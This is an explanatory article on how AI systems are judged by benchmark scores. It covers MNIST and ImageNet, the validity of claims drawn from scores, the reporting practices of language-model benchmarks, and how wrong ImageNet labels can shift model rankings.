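# Judging AI systems by benchmark performance

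## What a benchmark is and how a score is produced

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed task with known answers on which researchers score and rank competing systems. The task may be to sort spam from ordinary mail, name the object in a photograph, predict the path of a car or win a game. Most of the systems come from machine learning, in which a program learns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. Recht (2026), referring to David Hume, points out in *Benchmarking Culture* that nobody can prove by reasoning alone that such a program will work on new examples. Researchers therefore test the program on new examples and count its mistakes.

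### The four parts, and one scoring run

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), the philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka break a benchmark into a task, a dataset split in two, an error measure and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that Yann LeCun and colleagues presented in a 1998 paper.

The task in MNIST is to look at a small greyscale image of one digit and say which digit it is, from 0 to 9. A system that assigns each input to one of a set of named classes is a classifier, and here there are ten classes. The data consist of 70,000 images, each with a reference label, meaning the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. Of these, 60,000 form the training set, from which the system learns, and the other 10,000 form the test set, which serves only for scoring. The error measure is the share of test images on which the system's first answer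 differs from the reference label. (The share on which it matches is the top-1 accuracy.)

LeCun kept the MNIST ranking on his personal website. *Datasets*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, reproduces it as it stood on February 2, 1999. A plain linear classifier had the highest error, 12.0%, and a combination of neural networks had the lowest, 0.7%. Current methods have an error of about 0.13%, and researchers regard MNIST as solved.

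LeNet-5 is a neural network on the 1999 list. Its developers train it by running training images through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The rules let them choose how to do this. For instance, they may add artificially distorted copies of the training images, which lowered LeNet-5's error from 0.95% to 0.8%. After training, they leave the network unchanged and feed in the first test image, a grid of 28 by 28 brightness values, without its label. The network returns a score for each of the ten digits, and the digit with the best score counts as its answer. A short script compares that answer with the reference label and records 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. After the last image, the script adds up the ones and divides by 10,000, so an error of 0.95% means the network misclassified 95 images.

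### From measured error to expected error

In symbols, let $f$ be the system, $D_e$ the test set, $x_i$ a test image and $y_i$ its reference label. The function $\ell$ gives the penalty for one answer, which in MNIST is 0 or 1. The error measured on the test set is then

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{|D_e|} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in D_e} \ell(f(x_i), y_i).$$

This number describes 10,000 particular images, whose answers everyone already knows. What people want from it is an estimate of the expected error, the error rate that the system would show over unlimited new cases drawn in the same way as the test set:

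$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}[\ell(f(X), Y)].$$

Here $X$ and $Y$ are a random new case and its label, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all such cases. Nobody can compute $R(f)$ directly, because that would require unlimited cases. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together allow us to use $\hat{R}(f)$ in place of $R(f)$.

The test data must be independent of the system. Training on the test images clearly violates this, because a program could then store the answers. Milder dependence, such as developers adjusting a system after seeing its test score, does not always invalidate the estimate, but it can widen the margin of error considerably.

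The cases must also come independently of one another from a single source. MNIST's history shows why the source matters. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) recounts that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) first released its digits with a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a harder test set written by 500 high school students. Systems that developers had trained and checked on the employees' digits had error rates below 1% on those digits and about 10% on the students' digits. Each figure was a reasonable estimate for its own group of writers, but it would be a mistake to use the employees' figure to predict performance on the students' digits. MNIST's makers mixed the two groups in both the training set and the test set. An MNIST score therefore estimates the error rate on further digits from that mixture of employees and students, which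 differs from the population whose handwriting reaches a post office.

The images in MNIST are not strictly independent either, though the problem is less serious. The 500 students wrote 58,646 digits, about 117 each, and digits written by the same person resemble each other. Ten thousand of these images therefore carry less information than ten thousand images each written by a different person. A weaker assumption is sometimes enough, for example that the test cases are a random sample from a specific population.

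Finally, the test set must have enough cases. A single mistake moves the measured error by a whole percentage point on a test of 100 images, but by only a hundredth of a point on a test of 10,000. The typical gap between measured and expected error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, so halving the gap takes four times as many cases. The number needed depends on the claim. A few hundred cases can be enough to distinguish a good system from a very poor one but too few to show which of two good systems is better.

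Even an excellent estimate of expected error applies only to the task as the benchmark defines it. In practice, digits usually come in strings written by one person, such as ZIP codes or the amounts on checks. If a classifier misreads 1% of single digits and its errors are independent, it gets about 5% of five-digit ZIP codes wrong. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, used NIST's records of who wrote each digit to assemble such strings, and found that classifiers that do well on isolated digits can do poorly on multi-digit numbers.

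### Where the practice came from

Handwriting was also the subject of the first machine learning benchmark. In the late 1950s, Bill Highleyman and a colleague, Kamentsky, used their own scanner to make a set of 1,800 letters and digits, and tried various recognition methods on it. Hardt and Recht tell the story in their textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021). Another researcher, Bledsoe, thought the reported results were too low and asked for the data. He used the characters of 40 writers for training and those of 10 others for testing, possibly the first time anyone had made such a split. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation later used the same split and reached an error rate of 41.7%. Even human readers averaged 15.7% errors on the full set. Because Chow and Bledsoe used the same characters and split, readers could compare their results, which was unusual at the time.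 Few others used the data.

Benchmarking became an institution through research funding. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, supported by the US defence research agency DARPA, gave a group of students one summer to build a significant part of a visual system. Promises on that scale repeatedly failed, funding shrank, and DARPA's staff had no agreed way to tell whether anything had improved. In the late 1980s they responded with what historians call the Common Task Framework, in which competitors work on a concrete problem with public training data and are scored on data they have not seen.

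Speech recognition was an early case. DARPA's programme manager Charles Wayne enlisted NIST to prepare shared recordings, including TIMIT, in which 630 speakers read ten sentences each. *Datasets* quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Church, who called the resulting programme "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and recalled that researchers who had objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour. Accounts of the effect on funding differ. According to the introduction to Quanta Magazine's interview with Hardt, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), a 1987 DARPA speech benchmark helped bring on a long slump in AI funding by showing that advanced AI systems could not beat simple statistical methods. According to *Datasets*, the slump was already under way in the mid-1980s, and Wayne's scoring brought money back to speech research.

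ImageNet did for photographs what TIMIT had done for speech, on a far larger scale. It is a database of more than 14 million images labeled by online crowd workers, but researchers mostly use the name for the annual competition that ran on part of the database from 2010 to 2017. The competition's classification task had 1,000 classes, 118 of them dog breeds, and about 1.28 million training images. Its main measure was top-5 error, the percentage of photographs whose reference label was not among the system's five guesses. The winner in 2010 had a top-5 error of 28.2%. In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer neural network, reached 15.3%, more than ten percentage points ahead of the runner-up, and within a year most of the leading entries used similar networks. The winning error in 2015 was 3.57%.

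### What counts as a case and an answer

The same scheme applies to very different systems. A spam filter, for example, sorts email into spam and legitimate mail. Each message is a test case, and the correct answer is the label a person gave it.

An image classifier names what a photograph shows. The photograph is the test case, and the reference label is the correct answer.

A game agent chooses moves in a game such as chess or Go, and each test case is a whole game against an opponent. The rules determine who has won, so the benchmark needs no answer key. The score is the share of games won or a number of points.

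A driving system predicts how traffic will move, or steers the car itself. In tests on recorded traffic, each test case is a few seconds of past traffic, and the correct answer is the path the vehicle actually took. In simulation or on the road, each test case is a whole drive, which counts as correct if the car reaches its destination without a collision.

The two formulas fit spam filters and image classifiers better than they fit game agents and driving systems. Playing a game or driving a car is a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change the situations it faces next. A car that brakes late gets into situations that a car braking earlier never encounters, so two systems on the same route do not face the same cases.

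### Why so crude a method drove progress

Hardt, who directs a department at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, has given the fullest account of why any of this worked, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2026) and in an essay for the institute. He begins by granting nearly all of the critics' objections. He accepts that fixed test sets narrow what researchers try, and that competition invites gaming, in line with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure degrades once people start to aim at it. Developers build systems that exploit accidents of the data, so scores overstate machines' abilities, especially in comparisons with people, and the results carry over badly to the world outside. He also accepts the moral objections, including that datasets pass on prejudices and that the people who label them are poorly paid.

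Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He is puzzled that they worked, because they should have failed on statistical grounds alone. Researchers put test sets on the internet and tested against them thousands of times, even though textbooks told them to keep the test set locked away until the end.

He answers by distinguishing scores from rankings. A system's accuracy on one dataset does not carry over to another, even a very similar one, but the order of the systems carries over surprisingly well. Popular image classifiers rank in much the same order on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Researchers also built a deliberately messy collection called ImageNot, which shares little with ImageNet except its size. When they trained the main designs of the ImageNet years on it from scratch, the order came out the same. The order is enough for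 a researcher choosing which of two methods to develop further, or for an engineer who picks a method from the ranking and then trains it on the company's own data.

This explains a lot, but the order does not always hold. On LeCun's 1999 list, a support vector machine, a rival to neural networks, tied with LeNet-5 at 0.8%. Such results were one reason interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s, according to *Datasets*. Neural networks showed a clear advantage only later, on benchmarks such as ImageNet. An easy benchmark can fail to show a difference that appears on a harder one. Hardt treats the success of benchmarks as an observation made in hindsight, and we cannot compare it with how the field would have developed without them.

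Hardt also doubts that rankings stay stable for large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. These models learn from huge amounts of web text, so an evaluator usually cannot tell how much material resembling the test each one has trained on. A weaker model may score higher because it trained on more of that material. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before comparing them. Benchmarks for language models also tend to merge many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top. As models become more capable than the people who grade them, evaluators have begun to use other models as judges, which favour their own output. Statistical corrections for that bias exist, but when the model under test is at least as good as the judge, even the best correction helps no more than doubling the number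 of human labels would.

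## Stating what the score is supposed to show

Suppose an AI system solves 15 of 20 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Someone might use a good score like this to claim that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) compares these two claims and finds the first reasonable, because olympiad and linear algebra problems call for overlapping techniques. It finds the second much weaker, because human reasoning also takes common sense and adaptability, which olympiad problems hardly test.

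An evaluator can directly measure accuracy on textbook questions by giving the system the textbook's questions. Mathematical reasoning, however, is what psychologists call a construct, an abstract quality that people can only infer from indirect signs. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. The evaluator therefore has to write the claim down before seeing the score, because anyone who sees the score first can choose a claim to fit it.

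Zhu (2026) took this precaution in *One Capability or Many?*, a study of a public ranking of language models on twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks stand in for paid professional work, and Zhu asked whether those four measure anything besides general ability. Before the analysis, Zhu fixed four hypotheses with numerical thresholds. One predicted that correcting for the models' release dates would shrink the main pattern common to all the benchmarks by at least 15 percentage points. The pattern shrank by 14.9 points and Zhu reported the hypothesis as failed, though a threshold set after the analysis could have been low enough for it to pass.

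The wording of the claim also mattered. The four professional benchmarks did not form a statistical group of their own, but the remaining benchmarks predicted the score on each of them slightly better when Zhu summarised a model's results in three numbers instead of one. (This held for the simpler prediction methods and reversed for those based on decision trees.) Someone who had asked only whether the four benchmarks measure "something distinct" could have reported either result as the answer.

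### A score and its assumptions

The validity of a claim is the degree to which evidence supports drawing it from a score. Freiesleben and Zezulka take this account from educational testing, above all from the work of Michael Kane, and put it in one line:

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

Here $M(F)$ stands for the measured scores of a set of systems $F$, $A$ for the assumptions, and $I$ for the claim, or inference. The scores and the assumptions together imply the claim. If an assumption is false, the claim lacks support even when the scores are accurate.

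Their procedure has four steps, which psychological and educational testers already use:

1. Write down the intended claim, with its scope and any smaller claims on which it depends.
2. List the conditions under which each of those claims would follow from the scores.
3. Gather evidence for and against every condition. This may include scores for subgroups, other people's studies or knowledge of the subject.
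4. Narrow the claim to what the evidence supports, and go through the steps again with the narrower claim.

Kane compares the smaller claims to the spans of a bridge, where one failed span can close the bridge. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore advise researchers to look first for the condition least likely to hold. The conditions they list are sufficient but not strictly necessary, so when one fails, a less demanding condition may still support the claim.

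### From 1% errors to "install it"

Suppose the developers of a spam filter test it on 10,000 old messages from several firms' mail servers, and it misclassifies 100. The claim "This filter has a 1% error rate on the test set" is about those messages, and it assumes only that their labels are right.

The first claim that goes beyond the test result is that the filter will misclassify about 1% of new messages of the same kind. Freiesleben and Zezulka call this step generalization. It requires the three conditions from the previous section: the test messages are independent of the filter, they come independently from one source, and there are enough of them. The second condition is hard to meet for spam. Senders mail out thousands of nearly identical copies, so 10,000 messages may come from only a few hundred mailings. The claim would be undermined if test messages were found in the training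 set, and refuted if the filter misclassified 3% of a large fresh sample from the same servers and months.

The next claim, extrapolation, is that the filter does about as well on other spam benchmarks. It further assumes that performance holds up when the mail and the exact sorting problem change, and that the error rate is informative about other measures, such as the share of legitimate mail the filter blocks. An error rate of 8% on a university's mail, or on messages in another language, would refute the claim. If rankings of spam filters carry over to other benchmarks as well as rankings of image classifiers do, it is safer to claim that one filter is better than another.

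"This filter is good at spam" is a claim about the task in general. Freiesleben and Zezulka call the step to such a claim conceptualization. More scores help less here, because the evaluator has to compare the benchmark with what people mean by the task. This step also assumes that the benchmark's sorting problem captures the essentials of spam filtering, that its messages represent the various kinds of spam and legitimate mail, and that the error measure reflects good filtering. The claim fails if the collection contains no phishing messages, or if recipients disagree about newsletters while the benchmark accepts only one answer. It can also fail because of a poor error measure. For example, ImageNet's top-5 rule gives full marks to the guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" for a photograph labeled as a miniature schnauzer.

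"Install it" is a decision, and it needs a rule for acting on the filter's output, for example "delete every message that the filter marks as spam". The new assumptions concern the rule:

- It reflects the costs and benefits of acting. One deleted order from a customer may cost the company more than a year of advertisements in the inbox.
- It is fair to the groups it affects. The filter might discard far more legitimate mail from people who write in a second language.
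- It has no harmful wider effects compared with other rules. Employees who trust the filter might stop checking suspicious messages themselves.

Evidence of any of these harms would count against installing the filter under that rule, but moving suspect messages to a folder might still be sensible. Freiesleben and Zezulka keep the decision separate from the interpretation of the score. A filter can be good at detecting spam and still be wrong for this company, so deciding against it does not show that it detects spam poorly.

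The company may not need the general claim. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether a claim rests directly on the measurement or depends on an abstract quality inferred from it. A company that tests the filter on its own recent mail can base its decision on that result without knowing whether the filter detects spam well in general. Regulators have a harder time avoiding claims about abstract qualities. Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for classifying AI models by systemic risk, and a score is useful for that only if it reflects the risk.

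### A case in which researchers had to narrow the claim

People can also claim too much on the basis of low scores. In the Fragile Families Challenge of 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes for 15-year-olds, such as school grades and material hardship at home. The models used data from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families since the children's birth. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score was 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for a layoff.

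Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that the models' poor predictions would show that life outcomes are inherently unpredictable only under two further conditions. First, the models must be varied enough, and the data plentiful enough, for the best model to come close to the best possible prediction. Second, the survey must have recorded the facts that matter. The models were varied, but the survey covered only 4,242 families and had 12,942 variables. Other researchers later interviewed 40 of the children and their families. One girl had better grades than the models predicted, apparently because of a strong circle of people outside her immediate family, which the survey did not ask about. The results support only the narrower claim that predictions from the data researchers typically have will very likely be poor, especially for young people in marginalised groups, though often better than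 chance.

### The rival account of validity

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) argues that validity belongs to the test itself rather than to claims based on its scores. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Whether a test is valid therefore has a yes-or-no answer that depends on facts about the world. *Validity Semantics in Educational and Psychological Assessment* (Hathcoat, 2013) contrasts this view with Kane's, in which one test can support many claims to different degrees.

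This matters a lot for a "reasoning" score but little for the spam filter's error rate, which is just a count of mistakes. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) adopts the rival definition for tests of AI, which would require a tester to show that the attribute exists and that it affects the scores. This definition is attractive because anyone publishing a reasoning score would have to ask what in the system it measures.

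Such evidence is hard to find. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026), defenders of the causal account could search for the internal components of a language model that produce an ability, accept that benchmarks do not measure capabilities in these models, or weaken the causal requirement. The last option would bring their account close to an older one, in which a concept such as anxiety gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and to observations. Freiesleben and Zezulka see no need to choose between the two accounts, because they think one is about what exists and the other is about what people may conclude from the evidence.

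### Why no finite benchmark stands for general ability

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) objects to the most ambitious claims about what a score shows. Its title comes from a children's book in which Grover, a *Sesame Street* puppet, visits a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the world. The museum's rooms display odd categories of things, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside.

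Benchmark makers who want to test general ability have the museum's problem. They can collect only a finite number of cases, and they choose them from the material at hand. For a limited task such as reading digits, an evaluator can describe the full range of cases and check the sample against it. General visual or language understanding has no such range, so nobody can say what a representative sample would contain. ImageNet's classes are one selection among countless others. So is GLUE, a language benchmark that combines nine tasks under the name General Language Understanding Evaluation. Adding more tasks makes the museum bigger, but there is still an outside. Researchers nevertheless treat top scores on such benchmarks as steps towards general AI, and companies use them in marketing. (The AI researcher François Chollet likewise separates skill at particular tasks from intelligence.)

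One reply is that benchmarks originally had a more modest purpose. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers now base claims about general capabilities on the method that DARPA adopted to get away from such claims. This reply defends benchmarks but not the claims, and Raji and her colleagues would largely agree with it, since they also want benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks.

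A stronger reply is that scores on different benchmarks tend to rise and fall together. Among the 96 model configurations for which Zhu had all twelve scores, every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Results on a finite set of tests therefore do contain information about results on other tests. But release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main common factor, so some of the agreement may be because newer models do better at most things developers measure. The twelve benchmarks also provide no evidence about an ability that none of them tests.

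The museum argument rules out reading a score as a measurement of general ability, but it allows the modest forecast that a model with good results on many varied benchmarks will probably do well on the next similar one. For a stronger claim, Freiesleben and Zezulka ask for a theory of the ability and test cases that sample the behaviour the theory connects with it. They add that decades of research on human cognition have shown how hard this is.

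### How often benchmark makers state their claims

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks define and justify what they measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and kept the 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. They used the language model GPT-4o mini to narrow these to 522. A team of 29 experts then selected 445 papers, each presenting a new or substantially changed benchmark, and answered a fixed set of questions about every one.

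Of the 445 papers, 78.2% defined what the benchmark was supposed to measure. But 47.8% of those definitions concerned contested ideas, such as "harmlessness", so about 41% of all the papers gave a definition that specialists widely accept. Just over half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what its makers claimed, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

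The test cases were often poorly chosen too. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% took their cases solely from datasets that were easy to obtain. Such choices can distort a score in ways that are hard to notice. An exam that forbids calculators, for instance, uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on it doesn't reliably show how well the model handles large numbers.

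These percentages describe what the papers report, and a benchmark can be sound even if its makers never defined their terms. The experts' judgments also varied. For 46 papers that the team reviewed twice, agreement averaged 0.524, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The review leaves out benchmarks that AI companies released without a conference paper.

Bean and colleagues examine GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics word problems, in more detail. Its makers presented it as useful for probing the "informal reasoning ability" of language models. Bean and colleagues judge it generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics, but say its makers should have explained how such problems relate to logical reasoning more broadly. The problems also require reading comprehension and arithmetic, so a model can get one wrong without having reasoned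 badly.

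## Checking the answer key: ImageNet's labels

The claims about the spam filter assumed that the labels on the test messages were right. With thousands of test cases, some labels are bound to be wrong, so the score reflects the labelers' mistakes as well as the system's. ImageNet is a good place to study this problem because several groups have rechecked its labels. They checked the validation set, 50,000 photographs that researchers use as a test set because the labels for the competition's real test set are not public.

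### Where the labels came from

ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database that arranges English words by meaning. The makers searched the web for each class name, collected the pictures, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to check them. According to Freiesleben and Zezulka, at least ten workers looked at each image, and the makers removed duplicates and images on which the workers disagreed. Because the workers only had to confirm or reject a proposed label, an image's reference label is usually the search term used to find it.

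Removing disputed images gets rid of a mistake made by one worker, but not one made by most workers. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) describe a photograph of a snake labeled "Saharan horned viper". They traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that the snake was a sidewinder, which looks almost the same to anyone but an expert. The images that remain, which everyone agrees on, may also be less varied than the ones people meet elsewhere.

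Other labels are correct but incomplete. One photograph labeled "computer mouse" also shows a keyboard, a desk, a mobile phone and a T-shirt, which are all ImageNet classes. A system that answers "computer keyboard" is marked wrong even though there is a keyboard in the picture.

The classes overlap too. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate classes, every "bathtub" is also a "tub", and a "space bar" is part of a "computer keyboard". The "tiger cat" class includes striped house cats, small wild cats called oncillas, and tigers. To do well on such a class, a system has to learn how ImageNet's makers happened to use the name.

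### Five guesses instead of one

The competition's remedy was top-5 scoring, which counts a system as correct if any of its five guesses for an image matches the label. A system can name both snakes, or list the mouse, keyboard, desk, phone and T-shirt in the desk photograph, and be right whichever one is the label.

Top-5 scoring can accept a poor list of guesses and reject a reasonable one. The list in the previous section gets full marks for a miniature schnauzer even though its other guesses include a tiger and a shovel. Freiesleben and Zezulka contrast it with the guesses "standard schnauzer", "giant schnauzer", "mailbox", "street sign" and "Irish terrier". All five are plausible for a picture of a dog sitting on a street, but the list counts as an error because it doesn't include "miniature schnauzer".

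Top-5 scoring also doesn't test whether a system recognises everything in the picture. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, propose allowing as many guesses as the picture has valid labels. If a photograph has three valid labels, they compare the system's three highest-ranked classes with those labels. This is fairer, but somebody first has to find all the valid labels.

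### The relabelings

Lucas Beyer and colleagues did this for the whole validation set in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020). A set of models proposed classes for each photograph, and human raters accepted or rejected each proposal. A system's first answer counts as correct if it matches any accepted label. These labels are known as ReaL, and 14.9% of the images have more than one. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, counts 15.7% of the original labels as wrong by this standard. The method may account for some of those errors, because the raters could only accept classes that a model had proposed, and they accepted none for 6% of the images.

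In 2021 Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller searched for wrong labels in ten popular datasets (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*). For ImageNet, their program flagged the 5,440 images for which a neural network, ResNet-50, rated another class much more probable than the reference label. Five crowd workers then said whether they saw the reference label, the network's alternative, both or neither in each flagged image. Northcutt and colleagues counted a label as an error if fewer than three of the five workers backed it, and found 2,916 errors, about 6% of the validation set.

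That is a lower bound, because nobody had looked at the other 89% of the images. So the researchers had experts review a sample of flagged and unflagged images, spending about 67 seconds on each label, compared with the crowd workers' 5. The experts found a problem with 16% of the unflagged images, and Northcutt and colleagues raised their estimate for ImageNet to nearly 20%. However, more than half of the problems in the unflagged images were cases where both labels applied. Without these cases, the experts' figures imply that about 9% of the labels are plainly wrong.

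ReImageNet, by Volkov and colleagues, is the most thorough relabeling so far. The researchers trained seven annotators, who went through all 50,000 images. The annotators worked on groups of related classes, typically about seven classes per group, so that nobody had to keep 1,000 in mind. Before labeling, an annotator looked through the pictures in a class and wrote a working definition of it. The annotators then drew a box around each object that belonged to an ImageNet class. Software suggested boxes and showed the 20 most probable classes, and for animals and plants the annotators could consult iNaturalist, a website with photographs that experts have checked.

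The researchers kept changing the annotators' instructions. At first they asked for every visible object to be marked, but the labels then depended on how hard each person looked for small objects, such as a sock a few dozen pixels wide. They changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. The researchers also redefined a class whenever its name didn't fit its pictures. "Ear, spike, capitulum", for instance, nominally refers to spikes of grain, but almost all of its pictures show corn. A stricter reading of the original definitions would probably have produced more wrong labels.

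Volkov and colleagues report that about 12% of the original labels are wrong, 33.3% of the images have several valid labels, and 3.8% show no ImageNet class. These figures overlap. The 6,036 images with wrong labels consist of 1,886 that show no ImageNet class, 2,763 with one valid label that differs from the original, and 1,387 with several valid labels that don't include the original.

They then scored ten models against both sets of labels on the 48,114 images that show at least one ImageNet class. The models belong to three families: supervised classifiers, which learn from ImageNet's labeled training images; image–text models, which learn from captioned pictures; and multimodal language models, which are chatbots that accept pictures.

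| Family | Models tested | Top-1 accuracy, original labels | Top-1 accuracy, new labels | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multimodal language models | GPT-5.4, Qwen3-VL, Gemma 4 | 69.5–72.5% | 74.9–77.6% | 5.1–6.1 |
| Image–text models | three versions of SigLIP | 84.9–86.7% | 87.9–89.0% | 2.3–3.0 |
| Supervised classifiers | DINOv3, EffNetV2, EffNet-L2, EVA-02 | 86.5–91.3% | 87.7–91.4% | 0.05–1.2 |

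The models that depend least on ImageNet's training labels gain the most. Part of the gain comes from the more lenient scoring, since any valid label now counts. Volkov and colleagues also cut out 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one labeled object, so that each picture again has one right answer. On these, the largest SigLIP model scores higher (78.9%) than EVA-02 (77.8%), which had the best score on full photographs with either set of labels. The supervised classifiers may be at a disadvantage here because they trained on full photographs.

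The new labels aren't final either, and a second round of checking is still under way. All seven annotators have a European background, none is an expert on the fine-grained classes, and the software's suggestions may have influenced them. Guo compared ReImageNet with ReaL and found that, for 86% of the images, the two agreed on whether the original label was right. Only 3,008 of the original labels, about 6%, were wrong according to both.

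### When wrong labels change the ranking

If wrong labels cost every system the same number of points, the ranking would stay as it is. The trouble starts when some systems reproduce the wrong labels more often than others. Let $\varepsilon$ be the share of wrong labels, $c$ a system's accuracy on the correctly labeled images, and $m$ the share of wrong labels that the system gives as its own answer. Its score is then

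$$(1-\varepsilon)\,c + \varepsilon\, m.$$

Suppose 12% of the labels are wrong. Model A is right on 95% of the correctly labeled images and matches 30% of the wrong labels, so it scores 0.88 × 95% + 0.12 × 30% = 87.2%. Model B is right on only 93% of the correctly labeled images but matches 60% of the wrong labels, so it scores 89.0% and ranks above A. A model that classified every image correctly would score 88.0% and also rank below B.

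A model can match so many wrong labels because the training labels came from the same kind of web search and workers as the test labels. If the training set also contains sidewinders labeled as horned vipers, learning this mistake raises the test score. EVA-02 seems to have learned many such mistakes. Volkov and colleagues' figures imply that it gave the original wrong label on at least a third of the 4,150 mislabeled images that show an ImageNet class. Random guessing among 1,000 classes would almost never match the wrong label.

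Northcutt and colleagues ranked 34 models on 1,428 ImageNet images for which the crowd workers had agreed on a different label. NASNet, a large network, came first with the original labels and 29th with the corrected ones. ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of correcting the labels, because an image was included only if the workers preferred the alternative that ResNet-50 had suggested. That favours networks similar to ResNet-50, which itself rose to second place.

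Correcting the labels left the ranking of these 34 models on the full validation set largely unchanged. But Northcutt and colleagues estimate that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if the share of such mislabeled images rose from about 3% to 9%. This estimate matters for a company whose own labels contain more errors than ImageNet's.

Hardt's group is more optimistic. In *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the group says it has proved that noisy labels are no problem for reliable benchmarking, and that with unreliable labelers it is best to collect only one label per case. Suppose there is money for 10,000 labels and the aim is only to find out which system is better. Labeling 10,000 images once each works better than the usual method of having five people label each of 2,000 images and taking the majority answer, because the additional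 images more than make up for the extra mistakes.

The theorem, which Florian Dorner and Hardt published in *Don't Label Twice* (2024), is about two classifiers that choose between two classes. A simple calculation shows why the order can survive. If each label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whatever the image, a system with true accuracy $a$ has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-\varepsilon) + (1-a)\,\varepsilon = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,a.$$

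With 12% wrong labels, true accuracies of 95% and 93% become 84.2% and 82.7%. The gap shrinks, but the better system stays ahead as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong and there are enough test cases. This calculation holds only if the labelers' mistakes are unrelated to the systems' mistakes, which isn't true of ImageNet because its wrong labels follow patterns that a system can learn. With 1,000 classes, a system that leads by two points on correctly labeled images loses first place once its rival matches about 15 percentage points more of the wrong labels.

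The group also has good experimental evidence that rankings can survive a lot of label noise. Nobody checked the labels in ImageNot, which come only from the text around pictures on the web, yet its ranking of networks matches ImageNet's. The evidence isn't quite conclusive, because the networks trained on labels from the same source as the test labels, so being better at learning the labels' quirks would have helped a network on both datasets.

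ImageNet rankings are fairly reliable when the gap between systems is large or the systems learned in similar ways, but less so when systems from different families have close scores. In Volkov and colleagues' comparison, EffNetV2, a supervised classifier, ranks third of ten with the original labels but fifth with the new ones, behind two SigLIP models it had beaten.

### The human score

Wrong labels also affect comparisons with people. When the winning top-5 error fell to 3.57% in 2015, many accounts compared it with a human error of 5.1%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015), the competition's reference paper, reports that figure for one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford. He practiced on 500 images and then labeled 1,500 from the test set, giving five guesses for each. A second person, who had practiced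 less, labeled 258 images and had an error of 12%.

So the "human error" rate comes from one well-prepared volunteer, and with 1,500 images it has a margin of error of about one percentage point either way. Many of his mistakes involved fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, or classes he had forgotten were on the list. A classifier trained on more than a million labeled examples doesn't have that problem. His correct answers could also count as mistakes where the reference label was wrong.

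*Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) made a fairer comparison, in which five people trained for the task and any valid label for an image counted as correct. Only the newest models of 2020 were as accurate as the best of the five. On the 590 object classes, which exclude animals, people were about four percentage points more accurate than the best model. By this test, models matched people about five years later than the 5.1% figure suggested, and only on the full list of classes.

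Since then, human judgment has become a less reliable standard. Northcutt and colleagues' experts initially agreed with each other on only 77% of the images. For ReImageNet, researchers collected difficult images on which the language model GPT-4o and a trained annotator had given different answers. When the annotators looked again, they accepted the model's answer or added it to their own in about half of these cases.

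### When the remaining errors are the labelers'

A benchmark is saturated when most of the remaining errors counted against the best systems are mistakes in the reference labels. Higher scores are then weak evidence of better performance on the task, and some improvements come from matching the labelers' mistakes.

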